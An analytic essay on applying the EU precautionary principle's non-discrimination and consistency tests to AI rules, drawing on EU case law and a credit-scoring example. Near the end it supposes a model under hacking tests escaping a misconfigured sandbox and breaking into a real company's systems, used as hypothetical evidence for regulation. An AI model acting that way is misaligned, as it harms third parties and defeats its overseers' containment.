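# Non-discrimination and consistency in the EU precautionary principle, applied to AI rules

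## What the two principles say and whether they apply to AI

The precautionary principle is a rule of European Union law that lets public authorities take protective measures before scientists have established whether a risk exists or how large it is. It entered the EU treaties as a principle of environmental policy, and EU institutions have since applied it to food, chemicals and pesticides. Because authorities can act on incomplete evidence, they also have room to act arbitrarily, for instance by burdening foreign products or by treating a new technology far more harshly than an old one with similar dangers. The main official guidance on avoiding this is the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes its laws.

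Two of the principles in the Communication work by comparison. Under non-discrimination, lawmakers should treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise. Under consistency, a precautionary measure should resemble the measures that authorities have already taken in equivalent areas where the science is complete. Both principles suggest testing a rule on artificial intelligence by comparing it with the law's treatment of something else and asking whether there is a good reason for the difference. "Non-discrimination" here concerns how lawmakers treat products, firms and activities, which is a separate subject from the law on race, sex and biased algorithms.

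### The Communication of 2000

In April 1999 the Council, made up of member states' ministers, urged the European Commission to develop guidelines for applying the precautionary principle. The Commission published them on 2 February 2000. Its press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), refers to recent events that had shaken public confidence because decisions, or failures to decide, lacked full scientific support.

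The European Commission was also worried about trade. One of the Communication's four aims was to avoid unwarranted use of the principle "as a disguised form of protectionism", and the Commission insisted that its approach complied with World Trade Organization rules. The two comparative principles make most sense in light of this concern. A government that wants to keep out foreign beef can always point to some uncertain hazard in it, but a ban is harder to justify if the government must also show that it treats domestic beef the same way.

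The Commission separated the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. Three conditions govern whether to act. Officials must have identified a potential harm, scientists must have evaluated the available data as fully as they can, and the risk must remain too uncertain to determine. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, lists the same three preconditions. In the Commission's view, the lack of a demonstrated causal link or a numerical probability does not justify inaction, and officials should give due weight even to a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Meeting the conditions does not oblige authorities to regulate. They may decide to do nothing, fund research or just inform the public, because the level of protection, meaning how much risk a society accepts, is a political choice.

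If the authorities act, five general principles apply: proportionality to the chosen level of protection, non-discrimination, consistency, examination of the benefits and costs of acting or not acting, and review as the science develops.

### Non-discrimination and consistency in detail

Under section 6.3.2 of the Communication, on non-discrimination, lawmakers should not treat similar situations differently or different situations in the same way. A rule that placed identical duties on a spam filter and a surgical robot would therefore need as much justification as one that treated two similar robots differently.

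The European Commission then adds that measures should aim at equivalent protection, and that authorities should not draw arbitrary distinctions based on a product's origin or production process. A more dangerous product may well need stricter measures to reach the same level of protection as a safer one. Origin or production process can still be a legitimate reason for different treatment if it changes the risk. The Commission did not have software in mind, but the nearest analogue to a production process is presumably how developers build a system, for example by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. On that reading, training would justify separate rules only where it affects the danger. Sometimes it plausibly does, because engineers find it much harder to predict a trained system's behavior from its internal workings.

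Section 6.3.3 gives consistency a general and a specific form. In general, measures should fit with those already adopted in similar circumstances or using similar approaches. The specific form applies when gaps in the data prevent risk assessors from characterising a hazard, which they normally do by relating dose to effect and estimating how much of the population or the environment the hazard reaches. In that case, the Commission tells officials to take measures comparable in nature and scope to those in "equivalent areas in which all the scientific data are available".

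The consistency principle takes its benchmark from a field where society has already decided, with good information, what it will do about a danger. "Comparable" counts against rules much lighter than the benchmark as well as rules much heavier. But almost no field literally has *all* the data, and the Commission never defined an "equivalent area", so the phrase is usable only if it means an area where the evidence is good enough for an ordinary risk assessment.

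A law can satisfy one of the two principles and violate the other. Suppose a law requires imported AI tools that read X-rays to undergo the same clinical testing as older, well-studied diagnostic devices, but exempts tools made in the EU. The testing requirement is consistent because it matches the established benchmark, but the law fails non-discrimination because the exemption depends only on where a tool is made. Now suppose the law drops the exemption and requires ten years of trials for every such tool, while the older devices need only one. The law no longer discriminates among AI tools, but it fails consistency because it requires far more testing than the benchmark.

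The maker of an AI tool could perhaps attack the ten-year rule as discrimination against AI in general, but the lawmaker could answer that nobody yet knows how often the new tools fail, which is an objective ground for treating them differently. This answer is much weaker under the consistency principle, which already assumes that data are missing. Because "comparable" does not mean identical, the principle allows some extra caution, but it does not let uncertainty justify a wholly different kind of regime.

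### Legal force

The Commission presented the Communication as general guidance, intended "in no way to modify or affect" the treaties or EU legislation. For some years the courts nevertheless gave part of it real force. In August 2013 the Commission restricted fipronil, an insecticide, to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables such as leeks and onions, because of the risk to bees. Its manufacturer, BASF, sued, and in *BASF Agro v Commission* the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled those restrictions on use. According to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had breached the precautionary principle itself by not first weighing the consequences of acting against those of not acting. That weighing is the examination of benefits and costs in section 6.3.4 of the Communication.

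This duty was not demanding. On the same day, the General Court upheld restrictions on three other insecticides, all neonicotinoids, although the Commission had produced no formal impact assessment for them either. Bozzini and Stokes (2018) explain in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* that it was enough for the Commission to have acquainted itself with the likely effects, good and bad, and that the judges did not expect precise figures. The Commission's own 2017 manual for policymaking was stricter than the court because, as Bozzini and Stokes point out, it called for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision invoking the precautionary principle.

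After *BASF Agro*, a company could argue that if skipping one of the general principles listed in the Communication breaches the precautionary principle, skipping another does too, so a measure can be challenged simply for being inconsistent with existing ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled out most of this argument in *Arysta LifeScience Great Britain v Commission* (2023), which concerned thiram, a fungicide whose approval the Commission had declined to renew. The General Court had held that the Communication obliged the Commission to examine benefits and costs, and that the Commission had done so. The Court of Justice upheld the outcome but found the first holding to be an error of law, because the Communication's guidelines do not bind the Commission when it acts under the EU's pesticides Regulation. The Commission must still respect proportionality, which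 is a general principle of EU law.

Strictly, the ruling covers only the pesticides Regulation, and the judges did not say they were overruling *BASF Agro*. But they relied on the Commission's statement that its guidelines do not affect legislation, and that statement is not specific to pesticides. The guidelines are therefore unlikely to bind the Commission more tightly when it makes decisions under an AI law.

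After *Arysta*, the force of each principle seems to depend on whether it exists in law outside the Communication. Non-discrimination exists there as equal treatment, which EU courts rank among the general principles of EU law. Those principles bind the European Parliament and the Council when they legislate, so the Court of Justice can strike down legislation that breaches equal treatment. Consistency has no independent legal standing, so a company could not get a law annulled merely because it is inconsistent with the rules for an older technology. Judges might still find consistency useful when they consider whether a measure is proportionate or whether two situations are comparable.

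Parliament and the Council, moreover, never had to follow the Communication, which the Commission wrote partly to inform them of how it applies the precautionary principle itself. But judges can test legislation against the underlying principle. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* reviews cases in which challengers argued that EU acts protected people too little. She finds that challenges to legislation had mixed results, and that the Court of Justice tends to leave questions about procedure and the scope of risk assessment to the legislature. In *Blaise* (2019), a French criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether the pesticides Regulation was precautionary enough. Paulini's *Fact or Fiction?* recounts that the Court found nothing that could affect the Regulation's validity.

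### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring and certain harmful forms of manipulation. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. This category covers AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many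 different tasks. Providers of the most capable of these, classed as models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

Recital 7, in the Act's preamble, states that the common rules for high-risk systems should be non-discriminatory, consistent with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in line with its international trade commitments. "Non-discriminatory" describes the rules themselves, and its place beside trade commitments recalls the Commission's earlier concern about protectionism. The only consistency the recital mentions is with the Charter, so it has no counterpart to the Communication's consistency principle. Recitals create no duties of their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

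### Whether the principles reach AI

The Communication deals with dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Part of the AI Act easily fits this description, since an AI system that misreads a scan or misdirects an industrial robot can harm someone's health. The Court of Justice has accepted that the precautionary principle extends to internal-market legislation that protects human health, and the AI Act is internal-market legislation. But the Act also protects fundamental rights, and an unfair rejection by a recruitment program or a credit model need not damage anyone's health. The European Commission called precaution a general principle, to be considered "in particular" in the fields of environment and health, which leaves room for other fields. Extending it to privacy or equality would still go considerably beyond the text.

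Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that EU digital law has moved away from the precautionary principle. In their account, the EU's data protection regulation, its Digital Services Act for online platforms and the AI Act all regulate risk, but the legislation of the last decade does not formally invoke the principle. They describe three changes. Companies now carry out much of the risk assessment that public authorities and their scientists used to do. The harms are hard to measure, because regulators can count micrograms of a pollutant in a cubic metre of air but have no such unit for algorithmic bias. The usual outcome is a continuing duty to monitor and mitigate risks, whereas precautionary regulation would more often have restricted or banned the product. They conclude that constitutional values have taken over the role that science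 used to play.

They concede that elements of precaution survive in the AI Act, in its prohibited practices and in the technical threshold for models with systemic risk. The precautionary principle appears more explicitly in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. In recital (g) of its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), signatories recognise the principle's important role, especially for systemic risks where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. This condition is very close to the one that triggers the principle in the Communication.

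Recital (g) does not carry much weight. The Code is voluntary, this chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and the recital's practical consequence is modest: when identifying risks, providers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. This guides companies on what to look for but has little bearing on what the EU may impose on them. The recital does show that precaution has not vanished from EU digital policy and has reappeared where scientific uncertainty is perhaps greatest.

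A better reply to Vargas and De Gregorio is that the two comparative principles never depended on precaution. In section 6.3 the European Commission wrote that its general principles "apply to all risk management measures", and that relying on precaution is no excuse for departing from them. The principles would therefore still apply to the AI Act if it were ordinary risk management and not precaution. Given the rest of the document, it is fair to read the Commission as meaning only measures on health and the environment. That reading changes little for non-discrimination, because equal treatment binds the EU legislature in every field.

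The consistency principle is harder to apply to AI than non-discrimination. Its general form, that measures should fit with those adopted in similar circumstances, applies fairly easily as a standard of good lawmaking. Its specific form requires an equivalent area with good data, so the point about measurement is a serious objection here. Such areas clearly exist for diagnostic tools and robots, but the available comparisons are rougher for harms to rights. For example, researchers have long studied how human loan officers treat applicants from different groups, and their findings could serve as a benchmark for credit-scoring AI even though nobody can draw a dose-response curve for unfairness. The benchmark is less clear for a harm such as the gradual erosion of democratic debate, which regulators in older fields have not learned to measure either.

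## How EU courts test unequal treatment

Because equal treatment binds the EU legislature, a company that thinks a law singles it out can challenge the law in a national court, which may refer the question to the European Court of Justice. *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), usually called *Arcelor*, is a good guide to how the judges then proceed. In that case, French steel companies complained that they had to join the EU's emissions trading scheme while competing producers of plastics and aluminium did not.

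### The four steps in *Arcelor*

Under the scheme, governments give each plant a number of allowances to emit carbon dioxide. A plant that emits less than its allocation can sell the surplus, and one that emits more has to buy. The Court's reasoning about who must take part comes down to four questions:

1. Are the situations comparable, given the purpose of the law that distinguishes between them?
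2. Does the difference in treatment put someone at a disadvantage?
3. Does the difference rest on an objective criterion tied to a lawful aim of the law, and is it proportionate to that aim? The legislature has to demonstrate this.
4. If the law covers only part of the field for now, do lawmakers review its scope at reasonable intervals?

The EU institutions argued that the sectors were not comparable because they emitted very different amounts. The European Court of Justice did not consider this difference essential. It found the sectors comparable for the purposes of this law because every tonne of greenhouse gas contributes to climate change and any sector that emits can buy and sell allowances. The French court that referred the case had stressed that steel competes with plastics and aluminium, but the Court of Justice did not treat competition as decisive either. A comparator therefore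 has to share the problem that lawmakers set out to solve, but need not be a commercial rival.

The institutions also denied that steel was worse off, arguing that other sectors would have to cut emissions too, perhaps by costlier means. The judges disagreed because steelmakers needed a permit, had to surrender allowances for everything they emitted and faced a penalty of €100 for each excess tonne, while EU law imposed no such duties on the other sectors. Such a legal burden counts as a disadvantage even if a company profits from the scheme.

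The institutions therefore had to justify the difference. By their figures, the steel sector emitted 174.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 26.2 million for chemicals (which includes plastics) and 16.2 million for non-ferrous metals (which includes aluminium). The Court found the gap between steel and non-ferrous metals large enough to justify leaving non-ferrous metals out at first. The chemical sector had about 34,000 installations, while the entire scheme covered only about 10,000, so adding them all could have disrupted a new and complicated system. The Court accepted that lawmakers could start with a limited number of participants and learn from experience.

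The amount each sector emitted thus had little bearing on whether the sectors were comparable, but it mattered a great deal to whether lawmakers could treat them differently. The stage at which a court considers a fact affects who has to prove what. A complaint that the law should treat two situations alike fails at once if a fact makes them different, but if the fact only helps to justify unequal treatment of comparable situations, the legislature must back it up.

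The steel companies replied, reasonably, that lawmakers could have included only the big chemical plants, because just 96 installations produced nearly 59% of the sector's emissions. But that number came from a European pollution register that counts "facilities", which can be industrial complexes with several installations on one site, while the trading scheme counts installations. The register did not show how many installations the 96 sites contained, so the Court could not verify the argument and dismissed it.

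This seems a little harsh. Even with ten installations per site, the big chemical plants would have added fewer than 1,000 installations to a scheme of 10,000, and the legislature was supposed to bear the burden of justification. In practice, challengers who propose a less unequal alternative apparently need data in the same units the law uses.

The Court allowed lawmakers to start with only some sectors, on condition that they review the scheme, including the choice of sectors, at reasonable intervals. By January 2008, eleven months before the judgment, the Commission had proposed adding chemicals, aluminium and other non-ferrous metals. The Court based the duty to review partly on the aims of EU environmental policy, so the duty may be weaker in other fields. The Court did not specify what would happen if lawmakers neglected it.

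### Electronic cigarettes and the argument from novelty

The challenger in the European Court of Justice's *Pillbox 38* (2016) had much less success with comparisons. Pillbox 38, a British company that sold e-cigarettes under the name Totally Wicked, challenged the e-cigarette rules in the EU's 2014 tobacco directive. Manufacturers had to notify authorities six months before launching a product, limit nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre of liquid and comply with broad advertising bans. The company argued that the rules treated e-cigarettes less favourably than tobacco, even though e-cigarettes are less harmful.

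The Court answered that the two products were not in the same situation. E-cigarettes contain no tobacco, their users inhale vapour instead of smoke from burning leaf, and they were relatively new, with health risks that still needed clarifying. The Court added that the e-cigarette rules were in any case less strict than the tobacco rules. The company also argued that the e-cigarette rules were disproportionate because they were as strict as those for tobacco, or even stricter. The Court replied in paragraph 63 that comparing the two sets of rules was "irrelevant".

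The reasoning in *Pillbox 38* is hard to reconcile with the Communication's consistency principle. Tobacco is one of the best-studied hazards in medicine, and like e-cigarettes it delivers nicotine. A regulator following the Communication would treat the gaps in the evidence on e-cigarettes as a reason to compare them with tobacco, whereas the Court treated those gaps as one reason to reject the comparison.

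The reasoning also fits poorly with *Arcelor*. The Court listed physical differences between the products without asking how much each one mattered to the directive's purpose, which was to help the internal market work while protecting health, especially that of young people. Because the Court treated novelty as a reason why the products were not comparable, the legislature never had to justify the difference under the principle of equal treatment. Yet lawmakers themselves had used the comparison when they set the nicotine limit, which, according to the directive's preamble, allows a delivery of nicotine comparable to that of a standard cigarette.

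Paragraph 63 can also be read more narrowly. The judges had already found that e-cigarettes could have their own rules, and they may have meant only that lawmakers need not justify each of those rules by comparison with its tobacco counterpart. They also had independent grounds for caution, because a 2014 World Health Organization report had identified some risks from inhaling nicotine and toxicants, and the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out that e-cigarettes lead people to smoke. On either reading, lawmakers can defend separate rules for a new technology partly because it is new. That defence should weaken as evidence accumulates, which is a good reason for something like the duty to review in *Arcelor*.

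### Gene-edited plants

Two years later, in *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the Court did compare an uncertain technology with a better-known one. The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires developers to get authorisation before releasing GMOs, but exempts those made by mutagenesis. In mutagenesis, breeders change a plant's own DNA, traditionally with radiation or chemicals. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover newer methods such as gene editing.

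The judges agreed, reading the exemption as limited to methods with a long safety record. They reasoned that the risks of the newer methods might be similar to those of transgenesis, the insertion of foreign DNA, to which the GMO rules clearly apply. Many scientists were appalled. EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that some called the ruling "catastrophic" or "absurd". Professor Jansson photographed his cabbage before and after the judgment and observed that the same plant now counted as a GMO.

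The plant ruling is legally compatible with *Pillbox 38*, the e-cigarette case. In *Pillbox 38* the judges were deciding whether a clear choice by lawmakers was invalid, while in the plant case they were deciding how far an exemption reached. In both, they rejected a comparison that would have helped the new product or technique, with tobacco in the first case and older forms of mutagenesis in the second, because it lacked a track record.

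As guidance for regulators, the two rulings are much harder to reconcile. The possibility of similar risks was enough for the Court to put gene editing under the same rules as transgenesis, yet it treated the tobacco rules as irrelevant to e-cigarettes, even though both products undoubtedly share the hazard of nicotine. Most likely, the Court leaned toward protection both times, and this shaped how it used comparisons.

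The legislature has since changed the rules for plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) creates two categories for plants made with certain new genomic techniques. Category 1 consists of plants whose genetic changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, as the Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) explains. Once an authority verifies this, the GMO requirements no longer apply. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules, with some relief. Plants with foreign DNA get no relief. The Commission's reason, in the 2023 recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)411*, was that they might carry risks specific to the inserted gene. The new rules apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, so category 1 plants will have been subject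 to the 2018 ruling for ten years.

In effect, the legislature has written a comparability test into law. *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a European Parliament press release reproduced by Europe Sun, describes a shift toward judging plants by their final genetic makeup instead of how breeders made them. This is close to the Communication's warning against arbitrary distinctions based on production process. The scientific support came from the European Food Safety Authority, which found that category 1 plants pose no additional hazards compared with conventionally bred ones, according to Euroseeds' *EFSA confirms equivalence of Category 1 NGT plants with conventional breeding* (2024). Euroseeds, which represents the seed industry, called stricter rules for such plants discriminatory.

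*The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants* (2025) criticizes the test's thresholds, which limit the number and size of genetic changes. One worry is that a small change to DNA can have a large effect on the plant.

Lawmakers did not fully apply their own comparison, either. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1. The Council cited sustainability. But breeders can also produce herbicide-tolerant crops conventionally, and spraying those crops presumably affects the environment in much the same way. If so, sustainability could explain restricting the trait in all plants, but not why lawmakers restrict it only in edited ones.

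### Levels of protection in trade law

Under Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health, adjudicators compare how much risk a government accepts in different situations, whereas EU judges compare how a law treats people and products. Article 5.5 requires governments to avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions in the levels of protection they consider appropriate in different situations, if those distinctions result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Two products can therefore face quite different rules without any inconsistency, provided that the remaining risk is similar.

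In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body found that Australia had breached Article 5.5 by banning imports of uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases while admitting herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. A breach requires more than inconsistency. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the same body agreed that the EU had no good reason to ban growth hormones in cattle while allowing two growth-promoting drugs in pig feed, but it found no breach because the difference did not result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

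The SPS Agreement covers neither e-cigarettes nor AI, but its method is useful by analogy. It would have made tobacco relevant in *Pillbox 38*, because tobacco and e-cigarettes share a risk of nicotine addiction. The Court would then have compared how much of that risk the EU tolerates from each product. Under the Communication, too, the aim is equivalent protection rather than identical measures.

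### How consistently the EU applies precaution

Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, studied whether EU institutions apply precaution consistently and follow the Communication. They searched the EU's legal database for "precautionary principle" and chose 15 cases that looked informative, rather than a random sample: four directives, four regulations, three decisions by the Council or Commission, and four court judgments. They rated the use of precaution in each case from weak to strong, based on the severity of the potential harm, the standard of evidence and the strictness of the measure. A strong application typically means acting on little evidence and making developers prove that their product is safe.

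Garnett and Parsons rated three of the eight pieces of legislation strong, three moderate and two weak. They classed the potential harm as severe for both GMOs and offshore oil and gas. Yet lawmakers set a low standard of evidence for restricting GMOs and a high one for offshore operations, where companies need not reduce risk further once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The seven decisions and judgments were more uniform, with five rated weak. Garnett and Parsons conclude that lawmakers did not follow the Communication consistently, and that the courts came closer by requiring plausible evidence of a hazard.

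The result for legislation suggests inconsistency, but different ratings do not prove it. Engineers know a good deal about accidents on oil platforms, so the weak rating for platforms may reflect better data instead of a double standard.

The result for the courts provides little evidence of how judges review EU laws. All five weak cases ended with the rejection of a ban or a reclassification, and four of them concerned measures that a single member state wanted. Judges have reason to demand firm evidence from a country that obstructs trade with the others. They were far more lenient toward the EU legislature in *Pillbox 38*. The study's sponsor, Syngenta, also had an interest in the subject because it makes pesticides and seeds. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* states that Syngenta invited the research and insisted on complete academic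 freedom for the researchers.

### Lawful but incoherent rules

The Court gives the EU legislature broad discretion when a law involves political, economic and social choices and complex assessments. In *Pillbox 38* it held that such a law is disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Parliament and the Council could adopt e-cigarette rules that the Commission's impact assessment had never examined, because an impact assessment does not bind them. The equal treatment test is somewhat more demanding, since lawmakers must still point to objective criteria based on the information available when they acted, but *Arcelor* shows that this requirement can be easy to meet. The Court would probably defer to the legislature in the same way if a company challenged an AI law, which involves the same kind of choices.

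A rule can survive in court and still make little sense as policy. In *Arcelor*, the steel companies pointed out that the EU emissions trading scheme covered pulp and paper producers, which emitted 10.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but not non-ferrous metal producers, which emitted 16.2 million. The Court compared non-ferrous metals only with steel. It held that lawmakers could choose whole sectors at the start without applying one emissions threshold to all of them, but it never explained why they had included paper when they left out a sector that emitted more.

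## Comparing AI rules with rules for other technologies

Anyone testing an AI rule for equal treatment or consistency must first decide what to compare AI with. It could be compared with a person or ordinary software doing the same task, or with a different technology whose harms are uncertain and possibly severe, such as a new pesticide.

### Choosing a comparator

Comparing AI with an older way of doing the same task holds most things constant. If a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI model, the applicants, the loans and the harm of a wrongful refusal stay the same, so any remaining difference probably comes from the AI. Researchers can count errors in the same units for both methods. The older method also often has the track record that the consistency principle requires of a benchmark.

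This approach has two weaknesses. First, the rules for people or ordinary software may themselves be too lax, and matching them would make the AI rules too lax as well. Second, some AI has no real predecessor. For example, a general-purpose model that writes software, tutors children and searches networks for security flaws does not replace any one worker or program.

Comparing AI with another risky technology shows how much proof the EU demands before it exposes the public to something poorly understood. But a pesticide and an AI model have little in common except that their risks are uncertain and potentially severe, and a comparison that general can support almost any conclusion, depending on the technology chosen. The comparison must also suit the principle being applied. A medicine that has completed its trials could serve as a well-understood benchmark for consistency. Rules on genetically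 modified organisms (GMOs) are themselves partly a response to uncertainty, so they fit better under non-discrimination.

The choice of comparison can determine whether an AI rule is judged consistent with other rules. Almost any special rule for a chatbot that answers medical questions looks excessive if the chatbot is compared to a medical encyclopedia, which anyone may publish. Requiring some proof of competence seems natural if the chatbot is compared to a doctor, as does requiring years of trials if it is compared to a medicine.

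The best safeguard against a poor comparison is to start from the harm that the rule targets, as the Court of Justice did in *Arcelor*. If that harm is a chatbot giving the wrong dose, an encyclopedia is a fair comparator, because a misprint can do the same. A doctor is the closer comparator if the concern is that patients will rely on the chatbot's personal advice and stop seeing their doctors. Trying several comparators and explaining why each rejected one fails also helps. The Court did not really do this when it rejected tobacco as a comparator in *Pillbox 38*.

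### Credit scoring by a learned model and by a scorecard

The following example uses invented figures, and no court or published study appears to have applied the two principles to a case like it. Bank A uses a scorecard that its staff wrote by hand, which adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for missed payments. Bank B uses a model that learned from past loans which combinations of facts predict default. Each bank receives 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them (2%), turning away people who would have repaid.

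Much of the law treats the two banks alike. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to both because both process personal data. Its Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone, whether or not the computer learned its rules. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive requires both banks to assess whether a borrower can repay. If a lender uses automated processing for this assessment, the borrower can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review.

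The AI Act adds duties only for Bank B, because it lists AI credit scoring as high-risk. The model's provider, which may be the bank itself, must meet all the high-risk requirements, including checks on the quality of the training data. The bank must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

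Bank A's scorecard probably falls outside the Act because it only adds up points. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, an AI system must be able to infer how to produce its outputs, and software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. Human authorship alone does not exclude a system, however. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason from knowledge that doctors encoded.

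Many real scorecards fall in between. A statistician sets the points by logistic regression, an old technique that estimates how much each fact about a borrower changes the odds of default. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This could exclude regression itself from the Act, or only software that runs it faster. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments disagreed about this question, which delayed the guidelines. Lenders commonly use regression, so excluding it would free many credit-scoring systems from the Act, as the Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed out. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group,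 complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines left the definition unclear.

According to the European Commission, long-established use can indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. This resembles the reasoning in *Confédération paysanne*, where older ways of altering plants kept their exemption because of their long safety record. But banks' decades of using regression show only that they find it useful, and are little evidence of how many people they wrongly refuse because of it.

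The banks look comparable if judged by the harm they can cause. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that credit scoring is on the high-risk list because a score often determines access to essential services and carries a risk of discrimination. A family wrongly refused a mortgage loses the home whether Bank A or Bank B refused it. Since Bank B has extra duties, lawmakers need an objective ground for treating the two differently. Three possible grounds are opacity, scale and the repetition of one error across lenders.

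Opacity is the most convincing reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. An applicant at Bank A, which uses a simple scorecard, might learn that she lost 15 points for missing a payment she had made, and get the decision reversed. An applicant at Bank B, which uses a learned model that combines hundreds of facts, may find the decision harder to dispute. Suppose the two systems are equally accurate and each wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If 1,500 of them get the decision corrected at Bank A but only 500 do at Bank B, 500 people remain wrongly refused at Bank A and 1,500 at Bank B. This difference would justify duties to document, test and explain the model. It would not justify a rule based purely on technique, because a bank can keep a simple scorecard secret and some learned models are easy to read. Lawmakers could answer that inspectors cannot measure the opacity of each system,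 and that whether a system learns is a workable proxy. After *Arcelor*, the Court would probably accept that argument.

Scale is a much weaker reason for treating the two banks differently, because a computer can apply a handwritten scorecard to 100,000 people as easily as it can run a learned model. Scale would matter if either bank were compared with a loan officer who sees a few hundred applicants a year.

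The 2% figure doesn't show whether the same people are wrongly refused repeatedly, which is a serious harm. Suppose everyone whom Bank B wrongly refuses applies to a second bank. If that bank has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, it will wrongly refuse only 2% of the 2,000, or 40 people. If it uses the same model on the same data, it will refuse all 2,000. This harm comes from lenders sharing a system, though, and they can share a scorecard too. The European Commission would treat an AI system as high-risk when a credit agency passes its scores to lenders or landlords, but an agency that sold handwritten scores to every lender in a country could shut out just as many people. Repeated error would be a stronger reason to treat AI differently if learned models were more uniform across lenders than scorecards are, perhaps because fewer companies supply them.

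Opacity would therefore probably justify the extra duties on Bank B in court. The duties are harder to defend as policy if the Act covers a readable regression model but not a secret scorecard that half the market uses.

### The most capable models and prior authorisation

No obvious older method does everything that the most capable general-purpose models do, so it is more useful to compare them with other risky technologies. In the EU, medicines, pesticides and GMOs all need a public authority's approval before a company can put them on the market.

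Section 6.4 of the Communication explains how this prior authorisation shifts the burden of proof. The law treats a product that needs authorisation as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Other products may be sold until someone, possibly a user, consumer group or public authority, shows that they are dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe, because it can then be sold only if it needs no authorisation. The European Commission gave drugs, pesticides and food additives as examples of products that need authorisation. It also wrote that reversing the burden of proof cannot be a general principle and that lawmakers should consider it case by case, so the Communication does not by itself require a licence for AI models.

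The AI Act relies much more on companies. Providers of models with systemic risk assess those risks themselves, and no authority has to approve a model before release. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Vargas and De Gregorio point out that companies produce most of the evidence in the older fields too. A drug company runs its own trials, but the European Medicines Agency has the decisive say and can check what the company submits. In digital regulation, only the companies have the data and inside knowledge of their systems, and regulators mostly react.

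This difference needs explaining only if the dangers are comparable. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But a survey of opinion is weak evidence of a hazard, and under the Communication, officials should identify a potential harm and evaluate the data on it.

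A documented incident would be stronger evidence than a survey. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation meant to be closed, but a misconfiguration connects the model to the internet and it breaks into a real company's systems.

Such a case would make unauthorised intrusion an identified harm, but it would not show how often intrusions happen in ordinary use, or that a model could cause a far larger disaster. It would also be weak support for licensing sales, because the harm would have come during testing, before any sale. A closer parallel would be the permission a drug company needs before starting a clinical trial.

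Defenders of the lighter regime can argue that there is no agreed way to relate a model's capability to the harm it does, as toxicologists relate dose to effect. Under the Communication, such gaps do not justify inaction, but that is an objection only to having no rules at all. Without a standard to apply, an agency that must approve or refuse a model could make arbitrary decisions. The argument is weaker for harms that testers can measure, such as how often a model breaks into a system it should leave alone, than for harms nobody knows how to measure, such as damage to democratic debate.

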